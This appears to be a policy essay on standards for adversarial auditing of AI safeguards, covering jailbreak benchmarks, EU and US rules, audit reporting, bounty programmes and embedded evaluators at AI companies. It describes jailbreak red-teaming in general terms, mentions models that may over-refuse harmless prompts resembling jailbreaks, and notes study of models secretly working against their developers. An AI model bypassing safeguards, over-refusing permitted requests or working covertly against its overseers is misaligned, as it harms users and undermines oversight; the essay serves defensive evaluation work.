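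Suppose a filter stops 90% of attacks and a monitor catches 90% of the rest. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the same model is also sold through a platform that has the filter but no monitor, attackers will go there, and 10% of their attacks will succeed. Averaging the two success rates gives 5.5%, which describes neither platform. Layers can make up for each other's weaknesses when an attacker has to pass all of them, but a strong platform can't make up for a weak one that attackers can use instead. Assessing each major deployment separately, as GovAI proposes, would reveal the weak platform.

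### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons benchmark first sends a model plain harmful requests and then sends the same requests disguised by known jailbreaks. The difference between the two shares of safe answers is the resilience gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{safe share without attack} - \text{safe share under attack}.$$

Version 1.0 covers eight open-weight systems, with 24 requests in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. The results cover 11 attacks because the automated judge couldn't handle a twelfth. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack.

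Three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. If every system counts equally in the overall average, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak even if the request inside it is harmless. Errors by the judge are another possibility.

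The gap can also make a weak model look good. If the library's chatbot reveals 2% of endings when asked plainly and 10% under attack, its gap is 8 points. A rival that reveals 30% and 33% has a gap of only 3 points, though it is much worse at keeping endings secret. Maple and colleagues recommend looking at the gap alongside the ordinary safety score and a measure of the model's abilities, because a model can be perfectly safe by doing nothing.

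The benchmark assumes a weak attacker who sends one message, never sees the results of earlier attempts and uses only known techniques. Like FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which Timm and colleagues also built from known jailbreaks, it is best at finding models that lack ordinary protections. Averaging over attacks also understates what a real attacker could do, because a real attacker can keep whichever technique works.

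MLCommons is unusually careful in reporting its results. It withholds each system's results for individual categories because its judge makes too many mistakes for a reliable margin of error. The judge tends to classify safe answers as unsafe, so the published rates of unsafe answers may be somewhat high.

### The EU's rules

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't sign it must still meet this requirement.

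METR's template sets out commitments a company could adopt, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. A company whose model could help non-experts build a chemical or biological weapon would have to "verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot discover a universal jailbreak". METR states that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's risk tiers or their measures, so the requirement for thousands of hours is METR's suggestion and not European law. METR also states that the measures may not be enough.

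The suggestion is useful because a developer can't meet it with a week of testing. But testing can show only that the testers did not find a jailbreak, not that attackers "cannot" find one. METR cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but the public broke a later version within a week, even though a prototype had survived thousands of hours of private testing.

The requirement also doesn't specify who spends the hours. METR's hypothetical weapon-maker is a non-expert but can copy a jailbreak that an expert posted online. The testers should therefore be experts at breaking models.

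### British and American guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to name the threat actors behind each safeguard requirement, which would establish which attacker to assume. Adding a single number of hours would be hard, because in the institute's own results the time an expert needed varied about fortyfold between two systems.

President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, drawing on Reuters, reports that the accord gives no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews. A company could therefore keep its pledge with either a short audit or a long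 one.

Fable 5 was suspended in June without an agreed standard for judging its safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* says US officials improvised and passed on their concerns about the safeguards informally. No published rule set how serious a bypass had to be before officials acted, so Anthropic couldn't know in advance what its safeguards had to withstand.

### What developers should report

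A standard that doesn't require a set number of testing hours can still make developers publish enough for readers to judge an audit. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test a model both before and after adding safeguards. The first test estimates what an attacker could do after bypassing all the safeguards, and the second measures how well the safeguards work. Together, the two results can lead to quite different decisions.

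| Abilities before safeguards | The protected model reliably refuses | The protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Probably safe to host, and to publish the weights | May be safe for now, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous abilities found | May be safe to host with restrictions, but the developer shouldn't publish the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

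A developer who reports only that the model refuses doesn't say which row the result belongs in. OpenAI's cyber test of GPT-5.6 shows how useful it can be to report results with and without safeguards. The jailbroken model kept almost all its abilities with blocking turned off but solved only a tenth of the tasks with every safeguard on. Readers can see how much depends on the safeguards and how much got past them before OpenAI's repairs.

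Bowen and colleagues reviewed the leading companies' reports and found that few companies had tested both versions. Meta described its tests of Llama 3.1 for help with weapons in a single sentence, without saying which version it tested. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" model but didn't say how often it still refused. All of those models are now old. Bowen and colleagues all work at FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so they have an interest in more testing, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

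The second draft of the EU Code, quoted by Bowen and colleagues, would also have had developers compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". Some evaluators ask to test under both conditions. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and requests versions without safety training or filters as well as versions close to the one customers will use.

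McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose STREAM, a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM initially covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. An adversarial audit needs further details because its result depends on how the auditor searched. The audit report should give the auditor's access, hours, queries and computing for each kind of attack, as well as the model version tested and the reason the search stopped.

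It should also include searches that found nothing. Suppose a chatbot has a serious flaw that any one audit has a 40% chance of missing. A developer commissions five independent audits and publishes only the most favourable. The chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is

$$1-0.6^5 \approx 92\%.$$

The published audit may be honestly reported and still give customers almost no information. A standard could prevent this by requiring developers to register each audit before it starts and to account for all of them afterwards.

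If auditors publish only their successes, readers may think a model is weaker than it is. Ten published jailbreaks might come from 100 hours of work or 10,000, and the model would be much harder to break in the second case.

### Cost, secrecy and smaller developers

The obvious objection to an effort requirement is its cost. At an assumed $200 an hour, 800 audit hours cost $160,000 and 4,000 cost $800,000. Either is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. But if a developer offers five versions of a service and updates each four times a year, even an 800-hour audit of every update would cost $3.2 million a year. A standard could require the full number of hours only after a major change. After a minor one, the developer could rerun old attacks and briefly search for new ones. The standard would have to define "major" and should include changes to the filters, since these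 can weaken a service considerably even when the model stays the same.

Detailed reports could teach people how to attack, so MLCommons publishes its scoring rules and overall results but shares the prompts, templates and code only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. It treats every publication as irreversible and considers the "worst realistic harm rather than the expected typical harm". An audit report can follow the same approach. It should tell readers, for example, that three experts spent 200 hours on multi-turn conversations, but it can leave out the messages.

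Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the test, which is another reason MLCommons keeps its attacks private. If the model is hosted, though, the host can see the attacks as soon as the first test is run, unless the auditor has some protection such as a secure enclave.

A developer can't train on attacks that the auditor hasn't invented yet, which is an argument for standards that require a search for new attacks instead of a fixed list. But no two searches are quite the same, so their results are harder to compare. A standard could use both, with a fixed set of attacks for comparing models and a fresh search for finding new weaknesses.

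Smaller developers might struggle to pay for any of this. A flat requirement of 800 hours would be trivial for Google but could keep a start-up out of the market. It makes more sense to base the requirement on what the model can do. The test before safeguards is fairly cheap, and if it finds no dangerous abilities, the developer could skip most of the audit. METR's template contains a similar exemption. Its security requirements don't apply to a model less capable than an open-weight model already on the market, presumably because a thief could download the better model instead.

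A small company with a very capable model would still face the full requirement. That is hard on the company, but the harm an attacker can do with a model doesn't depend on its developer's size. Governments could help by paying for part of the testing.

### Reporting jailbreaks from outside

Independent researchers can add many hours of testing outside any audit budget, but developers benefit only if the researchers tell them what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that such reporting is difficult. Only OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before taking part. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

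These agreements are meant to keep attackers from learning about a working jailbreak before the developer can block it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that they restrict researchers much more than this requires. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one may not be free to warn the others. Some skilled people also refuse to sign, so the programmes lose part of the effort they are meant to attract.

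Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay, but its terms are otherwise better. Anyone can submit without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because the government had suspended the model, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than biological ones.

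Developers also grade the severity of the reports they receive, often by rules they don't publish. They have reasons to grade low, because admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing and a written record of a known flaw could help somebody sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish the grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

Researchers face legal risks because trying to make a model produce harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. The legal protection that companies offer to people who report ordinary security flaws may not apply, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from their flaw-reporting programmes. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviews the policies of seven major AI companies and proposes changes that would let more outsiders evaluate their models. РБК-Україна reports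 that more than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access and protection for auditors from retaliation by the companies.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by one set of rules, warn every affected company and agree on a publication date. Computer security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. The tool depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

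A clearing house would also produce some of the data that an effort standard needs. If it recorded how long each jailbreak took to find and what access the finder had, researchers could begin to estimate the efficiency factor from real cases. Those cases would leave out everyone who searched and found nothing, so the clearing house would have to record failed searches too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

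In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that such evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, says that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports.

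Ten days later, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's six staff can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

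Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Readers of a favourable review therefore need to know the evaluator's tier, because Anthropic might not have let a reviewer in the lowest tier publish an unfavourable result.

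OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study the internals of models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, which makes that agreement look more like consulting than auditing.

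Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

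The publication terms are mixed. Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says that OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers can at least know that evidence is missing.

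These agreements contribute less to adversarial auditing than the word "evaluator" might suggest. Apollo will investigate whether a model could secretly work against its developers, so the attacker in its threat model is the model itself. METR and Transluce are also studying the models' own behaviour. None of the four evaluators has agreed to spend a set number of hours looking for jailbreaks that a criminal could use, which leaves that work to OpenAI's other outside testers.

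Time is also limited. Six people working 40 hours a week for four months put in about 4,000 hours, which equals the invented standard's figure without an efficiency advantage. Apollo has to divide that time among four questions and will spend some of it learning how OpenAI works. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar point about METR's team at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compares the team with the much larger groups of examiners that work inside big banks.

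All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would change part of this. It would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and it would let the government block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape the rules in their own favour.

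Sacks's worry is reasonable if the law sets one heavy requirement for everybody, and weaker if the requirement depends on how dangerous a model is. Either way, a developer could meet a legal duty to allow outside testing by hiring a friendly tester for a week, unless the law or a standard behind it also specifies the attacker to simulate, the tester's access and the hours of testing.
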